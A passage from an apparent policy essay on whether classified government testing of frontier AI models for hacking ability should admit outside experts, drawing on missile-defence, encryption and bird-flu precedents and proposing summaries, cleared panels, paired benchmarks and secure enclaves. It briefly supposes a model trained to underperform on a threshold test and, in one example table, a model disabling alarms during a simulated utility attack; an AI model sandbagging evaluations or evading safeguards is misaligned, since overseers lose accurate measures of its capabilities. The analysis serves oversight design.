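No one without access could have corrected Foster as convincingly. Goldberger and Drell didn't need to reveal anything about radar or warheads, because the dispute was over what their group had concluded. Primack and von Hippel, physicists who clearly sympathise with the dissenters, thought the debate proved that people can discuss the general capabilities of weapons without releasing classified details.

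It is uncertain whether secrecy changed the Senate's decision in 1969. One more vote would have passed the Smith amendment, so a public statement from the President's current advisers might have been enough. But several former advisers had already made the same case to senators, who still divided evenly. Some supporters wanted Safeguard mainly as a bargaining chip in talks with the Soviet Union, and no finding about radar would have changed their minds. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to two sites each. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, testified that he had accepted the limit partly because he no longer expected Congress to pay for the full system.

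Scientific advisers lost influence when Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its current and former members had publicly opposed his policies on missile defence and a supersonic airliner. JASON survived, and in 1993 it did a study of encryption that the National Research Council's committee later used.

### The bird flu papers

The missile and encryption disputes both began with information the government had classified. The two H5N1 papers were never classified, and officials had to decide whether to ask scientists to keep parts of their own work private.

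H5N1 is a type of bird flu. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. That year two teams with American government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

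The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside experts, to read the manuscripts. On 20 December 2011, the National Institutes of Health announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication, but both journals held the papers back.

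Officials then looked for a way to give the full papers to researchers and health authorities who needed them, but had not found a workable one by the spring. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the participants, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They argued that health authorities needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier explained that ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had understood from press reports.

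The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned both scientists, read revised manuscripts and heard a closed briefing from intelligence officials. They then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board explained publicly that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that the details could improve flu monitoring. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted Fouchier an export licence to submit it.

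The briefing is still not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much it influenced the vote. The six who opposed Fouchier's paper had heard the same briefing, so it evidently did not settle the matter. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. Outsiders cannot judge that complaint either without a transcript.

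The board's change of mind is a reason to hear from outside specialists early, since some of the considerations it gave in March came from people who had not taken part in December. But the split vote shows that access to the evidence cannot fully settle such a dispute. Eighteen people with the same papers and briefing disagreed about how much risk was worth taking, which is partly a question of values.

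### How far the comparison holds for AI

These cases give some reason to think that outsiders can contribute to decisions about secret technology. But frontier AI differs from the older technologies in several ways, some of which make outside scrutiny harder.

| | Encryption | Missile defence | H5N1 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the technology | The NSA for Skipjack; companies for most software | The government | Two research teams | Private developers |
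| How quickly the evidence aged | Over years | Over years; the decoy argument hardly aged | Over years | Over months |
| What publication could spoil | The secrecy of the NSA's design techniques | Details of radar and tactics | Control over a dangerous method | The secrecy of unrepaired flaws; the value of the test |
| What outsiders could check without access | How a device behaved; what it cost | The physics of decoys; the published range | Very little about the methods | Released models; restricted ones only with permission |

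Private ownership of evidence can make it harder for the government to publish but easier for outside experts to see. The government could release the report that Foster misquoted whenever it chose, but it can't simply publish test logs that reveal a developer's trade secrets. A developer, however, can give outsiders access without asking the NSA. The National Research Council noted that experts could often sign a company's nondisclosure agreement more easily than get a clearance.

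What researchers can test and publish then depends largely on the company. Bell Laboratories supported Blaze's right to publish, even though his findings might reduce AT&T's sales. METR's investigators had less freedom to publish what they learned at OpenAI. Blaze also had a working device to test, whereas few independent researchers have access to a restricted model like Mythos.

The speed of AI development is a more serious problem for any review modelled on these cases. The Skipjack panel took 37 days from its first meeting to its report, a week longer than the maximum 30 days the government gets with a covered model. If Congress had convened a committee like the National Research Council's when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and it had worked at the same pace as the Council's, it would report in October 2027. UK AISI was testing a newer version of Mythos within about a month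 of the announcement.

A slow committee could still answer questions that change slowly, such as who should set the threshold and what should happen when a model crosses it. It would be little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

A published hacking task also loses its value as a test once developers train on it, whereas the NSA could publish Skipjack in 1998 without making the cipher easier to break. That risk is a good reason to withhold test tasks even when they contain no dangerous flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold a conclusion. Senators needed only a conclusion to find out that Foster had misdescribed his advisers' report.

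The missile case is the most encouraging of the three for outsiders, but it may be the least similar to AI. Bethe could use well-understood physics to explain why Spartan would struggle with decoys, whatever the secret details of its radar. No comparable theory lets a scientist calculate from public facts whether a new model can break into a water utility, so somebody has to run a test. Outsiders can still examine similar models, and they can criticise the test's statistics if they know how many tasks it included.

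The 1996 finding also does not necessarily apply to Executive Order 14409. The main measures in dispute then, the export controls and the plan to hold copies of keys, were public enough for people to argue about, although the committee could not find a clear written statement of encryption policy and Skipjack was classified. Under the order, the central threshold is secret. The committee's 13 cleared members had seen the secret facts, so they could tell the public that those facts were not needed to judge the policy. No independent panel is publicly known to have examined the NSA's benchmark and decided whether the public needs to know it to judge the order.

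## Do the reasons for secrecy justify excluding outside experts?

Few people in the dispute over Executive Order 14409 want the government to publish everything it knows about a model. Hickok, one of the order's sharpest critics, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Not all the order's supporters want to keep outsiders away, either. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien welcomed the benchmark on behalf of a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but their colleague Theo Bearman complained that independent evaluators had no apparent role in the benchmark.

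The disagreement is therefore mostly about which parts of an assessment to withhold, and from whom. Officials can withhold the tasks, logs, threshold and conclusion. They can also withhold the criteria, meaning the kinds of ability that count as dangerous and the steps they follow to reach a decision.

### Five reasons for secrecy

Some details of a test would help attackers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the NSA. One of them exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

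Secrecy can also prolong the danger, since a software maker can't repair a flaw it hasn't heard about and a hostile government may find the flaw with its own model. But officials can warn the maker privately, and most criminals are less capable than a hostile government, so it makes sense to withhold working attacks until most users have installed the repair. This argument hardly applies to the criteria for testing models. An attacker would learn nothing useful from an announcement that the NSA tests whether models can take over industrial equipment.

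Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may train their models on the tasks. Exam boards handle the same problem by keeping the paper from candidates while letting other examiners check it. An outside expert might leak the tasks or work for a developer. Those risks are a good reason to choose experts carefully and have them sign a confidentiality agreement, but they don't explain why the experts should need a security clearance.

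Developers could also try to game a published threshold. After the United States limited exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for Chinese customers that stayed just under the published limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. If Larkspur, the invented developer, knew the threshold was six successful attacks, it might train its model Finch to complete only five.

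Whether that would matter depends on how well the test measures the danger. If the tasks are good and Finch can't manage a sixth attack, Larkspur has made a safer model, which is what officials wanted. If Finch has only learned to underperform on tests, the threshold has failed. At present, though, a company can avoid the label by declining the review, so gaming would be a stronger reason to hide the threshold if the review became compulsory.

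Export controls offer a long precedent for publishing thresholds. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, they have for decades set public limits, such as encryption key length or computer hardware performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She thinks a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether officials will review that model. However, an ability to hack is much harder to specify than a key length, and De Mooy acknowledges that developers can get around a simple measure such as the amount of computing used in training. She would use a public measure to decide which models to examine and then test those models in more depth.

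A third argument for classification is that test results can reveal what an intelligence agency knows. *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, collected reactions from specialists at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. One of them, Jen Roberts, expected the tests to give the government a significant intelligence advantage, because it would learn before each model's public release how much the model could help an attacker. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also argued for keeping such knowledge private, though its columnist suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide.

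UK AISI has published hacking scores without giving away any obvious secrets, but results from a test modelled on the NSA's own techniques might reveal more. Publishing a score for each task might show a foreign government which of its equipment the NSA already knows how to attack, while publishing only an overall finding that Finch is dangerous would reveal far less.

Agencies have also stretched this argument a long way. The law protects intelligence "sources and methods" without defining either term, and agencies have sometimes used it to classify material from books, newspapers and public broadcasts. They reasoned that even what they chose to read could show how their analysts work.

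Companies may share more with a government that keeps their results private. Kit Conklin, another of the Atlantic Council's specialists, praised the order for pairing classified benchmarking with strong protection for intellectual property. But classification is a clumsy way to protect trade secrets, because a nondisclosure agreement can also protect them and the company can waive it. The case for keeping test conclusions secret is stronger, because a company that expects published conclusions to embarrass it can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and the government then learns nothing. British experience suggests that this risk is manageable, since Anthropic let UK AISI test a newer version of Mythos after the institute had published alarming results for the first version. But the institute left the names of many other models out of its reports, which may have helped it get access to them.

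Finally, officials may have to decide too quickly to wait for new clearances, but the shortage of time is partly the administration's own choice. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for a review instead of 30, and Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council pointed out that about two months passed between the announcement of Mythos and a coordinated federal response. Officials could have consulted outsiders about the test's design in that time, although a large committee might have delayed the response further. Even when urgency justifies deciding without outsiders, it is no reason to withhold the explanation from them afterward.

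The table gives a rough judgement of how well each reason supports withholding each part.

| Reason for secrecy | Tasks and logs | Threshold | Conclusion | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details would help attackers | Strong, until users repair the flaws | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Developers could game the test | Strong | Moderate; stronger if review became compulsory | Very weak | Weak |
| Results reveal intelligence | Strong, if the tasks draw on intelligence | Weak | Weak | Weak |
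| Companies share more in confidence | Strong for trade secrets | Very weak | Moderate, while review is voluntary | Very weak |
| Decisions are urgent | Justifies a delay | Justifies a delay | Justifies a delay | Very weak |

There are good reasons to withhold the tasks but only weak ones to withhold the criteria. The reasons for withholding the tasks support limiting the number of readers and choosing them carefully, but they don't show that all of the readers should work for the government.

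### Do officials classify too much?

These reasons would be more convincing if officials applied them sparingly, but people who have worked with the classification system have long said they do not. The best-known study is the Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997). Congress set up the commission, with Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan as chair, and its 12 members included a former director of the CIA, so it was unlikely to be hostile to secrecy.

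The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* found that officials classified more than national security required. About three million people in government and industry could mark a document as classified. Many of them did not know the proper procedure or even realise that they were classifying anything. Some officials admitted to classifying documents improperly because they didn't trust other agencies to protect them otherwise.

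Some government offices have also classified reports for status or convenience. A 1976 CIA study, described in Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), found that some offices used the highest classification because it made their reports look more important. One office routinely added highly restricted material so it could use a fast printing press and avoid a day's wait at the ordinary print shop.

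Estimates of how much officials overclassify vary widely. The same CIA study cites William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, who thought in the early 1970s that 99 per cent of the Defense Department's classified documents did not deserve to be classified. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, put the share at about half, and the head of the Information Security Oversight Office thought it might be higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. In January 2022, Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, gave no percentage but wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by slowing information sharing.

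All of these figures are opinions, since nobody had independent judges check a random sample of classified pages. The people who gave the estimates also saw different material, much of it old, and a new test containing unrepaired software flaws is more likely than most documents to deserve protection. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that the NSA has wrongly classified its tasks, though they are a stronger reason not to assume that a threshold or conclusion must be dangerous to disclose just because it is classified.

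Part of the problem is that an official who classifies a page must consider the damage that disclosure could do, but doesn't have to weigh it against the benefits, such as the chance that an outsider would notice a mistake. The official can follow the rules and still classify a page whose release would do more good than harm. The Moynihan Commission wanted Congress to require officials to weigh both. Nearly 20 years later, Tom Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out, according to Unredacted's *National Security Archive director Tom Blanton testifies today* (2016).

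Excessive secrecy may also weaken the protection of real secrets, because people stop taking classification markings seriously. According to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), the commission found that leaks had become "almost routine" and argued that the government could protect its secrets better if it had fewer.

### Errors and the choice of reviewers

The first argument against secrecy is that errors may go uncaught. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz warned that classifying technical information could do more harm than good "by stifling critical discussion and review".

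Defenders of the current system can answer that the NSA has many specialists who can check each other's work, and that each extra reviewer is another person who might leak the material. A simple calculation helps test these arguments. If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in the test, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. If each reviewer also has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

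The reviewers may not be independent, because people who trained together and work in the same agency tend to miss the same things. The third column therefore assumes that half of all flaws are ones that none of the reviewers would ever find.

| Reviewers | Flaws found, no blind spot | Flaws found, half in a shared blind spot | Risk of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 42% | 0.5% |
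| 10 | 97% | 49% | 1.0% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% | 9.5% |

If reviewers share a blind spot, increasing their number from ten to 100 raises the share of flaws found by only about one percentage point, but it raises the risk of a leak from 1 to 9.5 per cent. Defenders of secrecy are right that a very large group would be a bad idea.

Ten reviewers would find more of the flaws if five came from the NSA and five from elsewhere, and each group could see the half that the other misses. Each half would then have five people looking at it, so the reviewers would find 83 per cent of the flaws instead of 49 per cent. The risk of a leak would still be 1 per cent. Adding just two outsiders to five NSA reviewers would raise the share of flaws found from 42 to 67 per cent.

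The numbers are invented, and real blind spots overlap less neatly. Outsiders might also be more likely to leak than NSA staff, though they would have to be much more likely to leak for the risk to outweigh the benefit in this example. If each of the five outsiders had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking, five times that of the insiders, the total risk would be about 3 per cent. That would probably be an acceptable risk of leaking a score, but perhaps not of leaking four ways into real water utilities.

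The calculation also assumes that every reviewer has to read secret material. Reviewers who read only published criteria add no risk of a leak, so the government could have as many of them as it liked.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a second expert's opinion adds no evidence if that expert would repeat the first expert's opinion whether or not it was true. An NSA finding with ten signatures is therefore much stronger if some of the signers could have been expected to disagree.

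### The NSA's several roles

The NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models and, on the looser reading of the order, also decides which models cross it. Hickok thinks this could let the administration favor some companies over others. Suppose Finch and a rival's model each complete seven attacks, and the director labels only Finch dangerous. If the threshold and scores were public, anyone could see the inconsistency, but now only people with access to them could.

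It is normal for one agency to both set and apply a standard, and the NSA's director must at least consult other officials. But as Hickok points out, regulators of medicines and vehicles publish some of their criteria and keep records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Combining the two roles is more worrying when the work is secret. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit in September amid allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. There is no public evidence that officials have favoured any company, but secrecy makes it hard for honest officials to prove that they haven't.

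In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts the usual answer that overseers with access, such as judges and the intelligence committees, can check the agency. Judges often lack the knowledge to question an official's view of national security. Committee members may have the knowledge, but they also do most of this work in secret, so the public can't tell whether they are doing it well. The public would have the same problem with any additional overseer that worked in secret.

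Sagar concludes that democracies depend partly on officials who reveal wrongdoing without permission, despite the dangers. He would defend such a disclosure only under strict conditions, including clear evidence of wrongdoing and no disproportionate harm to security. An NSA analyst with proof that the director had manipulated the threshold to help a favoured company might meet them. But this check works better for wrongdoing than for mistakes, because insiders can't leak an error they haven't noticed. Outside reviewers would be more useful for finding such errors.

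The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it uses the models it judges. It was already using Mythos in April 2026, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the agency has since used versions of the model to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

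These uses could bias the agency's judgement in several directions. It might set the threshold low to see more models early. It might be lenient with a developer whose products it wants to keep using. And if a test reveals a flaw in widely used software, the agency's spies might want to exploit it while its defenders want the maker to fix it. The NSA reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years before it told Microsoft. An outsider who knows only that the agency has these interests can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

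The best argument for the NSA's role is that people who break into networks know the most about how to do it. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency access to the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The other agencies that could do the job also have problems. The Brennan Center reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI. Removing the NSA would probably make the tests worse, at least for a while.

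Himes's argument about access is convincing, but it doesn't settle who should set the threshold. He himself wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Commerce officials had been resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, so the administration knew about the alternative when it wrote the order. The NSA could run the tests and explain what a score of seven means, while another body decides how much danger justifies special handling. That decision is less technical, because it involves weighing the danger to water utilities against the benefits of a faster release.

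### Dangers that the benchmark leaves out

Critics also object that national-security testing draws attention away from other risks. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* pointed out that the order creates no new privacy, consumer-protection or anti-discrimination safeguards. Even excellent NSA testing for hacking risks may not show whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or treats loan applicants unfairly.

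One order doesn't have to cover every subject, though, and an intelligence agency would be an odd choice to test for unfair lending. Moving such subjects into the classified process might make matters worse, because evidence that is now public could become secret.

The order can still affect these subjects indirectly. If officials treat AI safety mainly as a hacking problem, they will tend to hire and consult people who know about hacking, and those people will decide which questions seem important. The order also leaves out some security risks. Bearman wanted the definition of a covered model to include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. If the criteria were public, outside experts could easily point out such omissions without seeing any test tasks.

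### Claims that citizens can't check

When findings are classified, the public is also asked to accept claims it can't check. Officials may use NSA findings about a model to justify binding decisions, such as export controls, even though the framework is voluntary and no citizen has to obey the findings themselves. Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council observed that Congress, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure will have to act on assessments "they cannot independently verify". A utility, for example, might spend scarce money on urgent repairs because of a warning it can't assess.

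Citizens often rely on experts they can't check, however. Most patients can't read a drug trial, and publishing the command logs would not help many voters. Goldman's work is useful here because he asked how someone without expertise can sensibly choose whom to believe. He identified five kinds of evidence:

| Goldman's evidence | What the public has on the NSA's judgement |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and their replies to critics | Almost nothing, because critics haven't seen the test |
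| Agreement from other experts | Only from people whom officials admit |
| Credentials and the opinions of those who assess experts | Strong general evidence of the agency's skill |
| Interests and biases | The agency's use of the models, which is partly public |
| Past record | No published record of its decisions on covered models |

The public therefore has to rely mainly on the agency's reputation. The NSA could easily fill some of the gaps by publishing the names of covered models and the dates of its decisions, which people could compare with later events. They might find that criminals often used models the agency had not covered, or that the covered ones caused little trouble. That record would be better than none, though it would be imperfect because early repairs might explain the lack of trouble.

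Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that a hidden evaluation defeats its own purpose, because a second opinion is meant to reassure people that the developer's claims are sound. This is only partly right, since a secret test can still help the government protect its networks. But officials can't expect the public to treat a completed secret review as proof that a model is safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, similarly warns against relying on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can verify.

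In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson offered a way to decide when secrecy is compatible with democracy. Some policies would fail if everyone knew about them, but citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they don't know about. Thompson considered easing this dilemma by keeping the secret only for a limited time or by revealing the general policy while hiding the details. Both approaches suit AI tests fairly well. The NSA could release a task once users had repaired the flaw it involves, and publish its criteria immediately.

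Thompson also argued that the decision to keep something secret must itself be open to public debate. For example, drivers can discuss whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are. The classified benchmark comes close to meeting this standard, because a published order announced it and people have debated it since. The August framework does not meet it, because the White House withheld an unclassified document without giving a reason that critics could answer.

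## What arrangements would let more experts take part without releasing dangerous details?

The White House could publish the August framework without any new procedure, because it isn't classified. Test results are harder to release, since a warning that a water utility needs may be on the same page as instructions for attacking the utility. Officials can try to separate the two, or they can let more experts read the page. Governments have experience with most of the methods below, though little of it involves AI.

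### Unclassified summaries

Congress or the President could require the NSA to publish an unclassified summary whenever it decides that a model is covered. The testers would draft the summary, because they know what the result means, and a classification officer would remove anything that could help an attacker. The table shows how this might work for Finch, the invented model that completed seven of ten attacks on simulated water utilities.

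| Classified finding | Unclassified summary |
|---|---|
| Finch completed seven of ten tasks. The threshold is six. | Finch is a covered frontier model. |
| It completed five of the six tasks that use flaws listed in public databases. | Finch completed five of six tasks that use publicly known flaws. The tasks are attached. |
| It completed two of the four tasks that use unrepaired flaws. One flaw is in the remote-login software of a particular pump controller. | Finch also exploited flaws that are not publicly known. Officials have told the manufacturers. |
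| Finch switched off the alarms before it changed the water pressure (log attached). | Utilities should measure pressure separately from the alarm system. |
| Testers stopped every attempt after eight hours, when Finch was still making progress on one task. | The result is a minimum, because each attempt had a time limit. |

A utility could act on the right-hand column straight away. Once Finch was on sale, an independent researcher could also repeat the six published tasks and see whether the model still completed five. The summary takes NSA staff a few days to prepare, and publishing the six tasks makes them less reliable for future tests because developers could train on them.

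The main objection to unclassified summaries is that they can be accurate but uninformative. In 2019 Congress required an annual report on the software flaws that American agencies find, with an unclassified appendix. The first appendix to become public showed that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but omitted the number they had kept for their own use. Readers could not tell whether 39 was nearly all of the flaws or a small share.

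Figures on electronic surveillance have been more useful. In 2022 the intelligence agencies disclosed that the FBI had searched for information about Americans as many as 3.4 million times in 2021, in data the government had collected by spying on foreigners. More than half of the searches came from one investigation of foreign hackers, so the total overstated how often the FBI usually ran them. But critics could cite the figure in their arguments, and the total for 2022 was about 204,000. A law on AI summaries should therefore specify which numbers officials must publish.

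De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, along with prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the scheme unless Congress renewed it. Ending the scheme might hurt utilities more than officials, because the testing would end too.

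### Cleared panels with a right to dissent

Someone from outside the NSA has to read the tasks and logs to find mistakes in the test, because a summary doesn't help if the test itself is wrong. A standing panel of perhaps ten members could do this, including specialists in measurement and engineers who run power stations or waterworks. Members would need clearances in advance, because getting one takes much longer than a 30-day review. The panel would advise the NSA's director before the decision and then publish an unclassified opinion, including any dissent.

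JASON and the Clipper reviewers did similar work, though officials largely chose their questions. The White House order already lets officials share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", so the administration could appoint a panel immediately, though it could also abolish the panel just as quickly.

Panel members can write an informative dissent without revealing anything dangerous. Two members might write that the test misses attacks lasting longer than eight hours, or that the threshold is too high, without saying what the threshold is. However, an agency that disliked the dissent could delay it in security review until people had lost interest in the model. The panel's charter could give reviewers ten days and require them to explain what damage each sentence they delete would do if published. A separate interagency panel already hears appeals about classification, and in most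 past cases it has released at least part of what an agency had withheld.

The United States has tried something similar in counterterrorism, where the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board hold clearances and review government programmes. In January 2014 three of them concluded that the NSA had no valid legal basis for collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The other two members published their disagreement with the legal finding. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

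The board later lost its quorum when Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. A panel can also stop meeting. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February 2026 that the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that Congress created, had not met in public since Trump returned to office. Fixed terms and a legal duty to meet would help, but no charter can fully protect a panel from a president who doesn't want it.

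### Federally funded research centres

Some people outside government already have the clearances. The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess frontier models. Universities, non-profits and companies run these centres under long-term agreements with an agency. The Congressional Research Service counted 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*.

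The Federation's author, Mingyan Liu, names four candidates for such a centre, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centre would act as an intermediary between the developer and the NSA, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud computing services before officials approve them for government use.

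Adding an assessor takes time and money. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income, unlike the auditors that companies are to hire under the White House Accord. Time may be the harder problem, since a review of a covered model can last at most 30 days and cloud companies have long complained that FedRAMP approval takes many months.

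The centres are much less independent of the Defense Department than of the developers. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that hopes to renew its agreement may hesitate to criticise its sponsor's test. The NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better check. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded centres, and their staff know about nuclear weapons, which the classified benchmark does not cover. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department, which would measure and evaluate models and could recruit from the same pool as industry.

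Liu's other, simpler proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the organisation supplies drinking water to more than 50,000 people and can install urgent repairs within a week. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models under no published criteria. Publishing criteria would let a rural hospital see whether it qualified and let researchers argue for a category of their own. The risk that thieves might target a partner to steal its access is a reason to withhold the partners' names, but not the criteria.

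### Paired benchmarks

Officials can also check a public test and a classified one against each other. The NSA would keep its classified benchmark, a civilian body would write public tasks of the same general kind, and both would test the same models. Officials would then publish the public scores and a single figure for how closely the two tests agree, without revealing any classified task or log.

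One such figure compares the order in which the tests rank the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). It equals 1 when the orders are identical and averages zero when they are unrelated. Suppose both tests rank six models the same way, except that the third and fourth are swapped. The correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94, and only one random ordering in 120 would agree at least this well. Now suppose the two rankings would have been identical if one developer hadn't trained its model on the public tasks. That model rises from fifth place to first on the public test and pushes four others down by one. The correlation falls to 0.43, which outsiders can take as a warning that the two tests now rank the models quite differently.

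Scale AI found a problem this way in 2024, when it wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set and kept them private. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the private problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the public set, while the leading models did about equally well on both. DualChem and the NIST platform that Kelley describes also use private test items, but no government is known to have published a comparison of a classified AI benchmark with an open one.

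A high correlation would not prove that the classified threshold is set correctly. The public tasks might rank models correctly and still be far too easy. Because there are few frontier models to compare, one odd result can also change the correlation substantially. New public tasks would have to be written as developers learn the old ones, and this may take the most work. But the check needs no new clearances, and it would give outsiders some evidence about a test they cannot read.

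### Testing without handing over secrets

When an agency evaluates a developer's model, the developer may not want to hand over the model and the agency may not want to reveal its test questions. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security.

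According to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing or copying it. Usually the researcher writes the analysis code using made-up data with the same layout as the real data. The data's owner then inspects the code, runs it on the real data and sends back an approved result.

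In principle, a professor without a clearance could check the NSA's scoring by writing a program that reads command logs and counts successful attacks. The agency would then run it on Finch's ten logs. If the program counted five successes instead of the NSA's seven, someone would need to find out why. Officials would have to inspect the code first, because secrets can be hidden in a program's output. They could limit the output to one number and still refuse to release it.

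A developer that wants to keep its model secret and a tester that wants to keep its tasks secret can use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The chip first gives both sides a signed record of the software it is running, so they can confirm that only the agreed scores will come out. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted tasks. In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small, old model instead of a frontier one. The trial suggested that the method works, but it did not show that an enclave could hold a model like Mythos and a whole simulated company network.

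Both sides also have to trust the chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves, and the NSA is unlikely to trust one with four working attacks on water utilities. For its most sensitive tasks, the agency will probably still want a copy of the model on its own network. NIST's announcement describes only plans and doesn't mention hacking tests. Its examples of what the work might help measure are AI's effects on the workforce and productivity.

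These methods could give more evaluators access, especially small organisations that developers don't trust with a model. The public would not learn anything from these methods alone, because only agreed results leave the system.

### Fixed dates for declassification

The default ten-year wait for declassification is far too long for an AI assessment, but officials could choose an earlier date or event for each part. The NSA might release Finch's score when it retires the test, and release each of the four secret tasks 90 days after the manufacturer repairs the flaw.

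Google's security team, Project Zero, has used a similar rule for years. It gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. By mid-2019, makers had fixed about 96 per cent of the flaws in time. They had a strong reason to hurry because they knew Project Zero would publish whether or not they were ready.

Governments can easily postpone their own deadlines for releasing secrets. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the President certified that releasing a particular record would do harm. Trump and then Biden kept thousands of documents wholly or partly secret beyond that date, and a large release came only in March 2025. Still, the law got most of the collection published, so a deadline that allows exceptions is better than none. For AI tests, someone outside the NSA could approve extensions,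 and only while a flaw remained unrepaired. That exception would matter because utilities sometimes run the same equipment for decades.

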